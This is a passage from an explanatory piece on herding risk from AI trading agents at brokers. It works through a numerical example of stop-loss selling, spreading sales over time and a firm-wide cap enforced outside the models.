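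In the US, the clearest steps on trading agents have been questions and warnings, which created no rules. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents at registered brokers. Barr warned of similar dangers in his November speech at the Federal Reserve.

### A choice for one broker

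Suppose a broker's agents serve 1,000 clients, who each own 100 shares of a small company. The price is $100, and 400 of the clients have asked their agents to sell if it falls 5 percent. Market makers can hold 10,000 shares, and slower investors buy up to 8,000 of these from them every ten minutes. If the price drops to $95, the agents offer 40,000 shares at once, and 30,000 have no buyer.

Using several model providers would not help, because ordinary code carries out the loss limits. Spreading the limits evenly between 3 and 7 percent would keep the average at 5 percent, but half of these clients would still sell by the time the price reached $95. Their 20,000 shares would be too many unless the fall took more than about 12 minutes.

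Spreading each sale over an hour works better. The agents then sell about 6,700 shares every ten minutes, which slower investors can absorb. If the price falls steadily by another $3 during that hour, each client receives $150 less than if all their shares had sold at $95, though most clients could not have sold at that price.

A false report could make all 1,000 agents sell. Even if they spread their sales over an hour, they would sell 16,700 shares every ten minutes, and the market makers would be unable to buy more after about 12 minutes. The broker therefore also needs a cap, enforced outside the models, of 8,000 shares every ten minutes for all its clients together. Selling all 100,000 shares would then take just over two hours, which leaves time to correct the report. The broker should divide the cap in proportion to what each client wants to sell. If it served agents in order of arrival,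 they would race to be first, as they do before a pause.

Before adopting these numbers, the broker should test them with fewer buyers. If slower investors take only 4,000 shares every ten minutes, selling over one hour would fill the market makers' capacity after about 38 minutes. Spreading sales over two hours and halving the cap would solve this, but clients would wait longer to sell when bad news is true. If a second broker of the same size adopted the same cap, however, the two could together sell twice what those investors buy, and neither would see the problem in its own records. They would have to share their totals or let the exchange set one cap for both.
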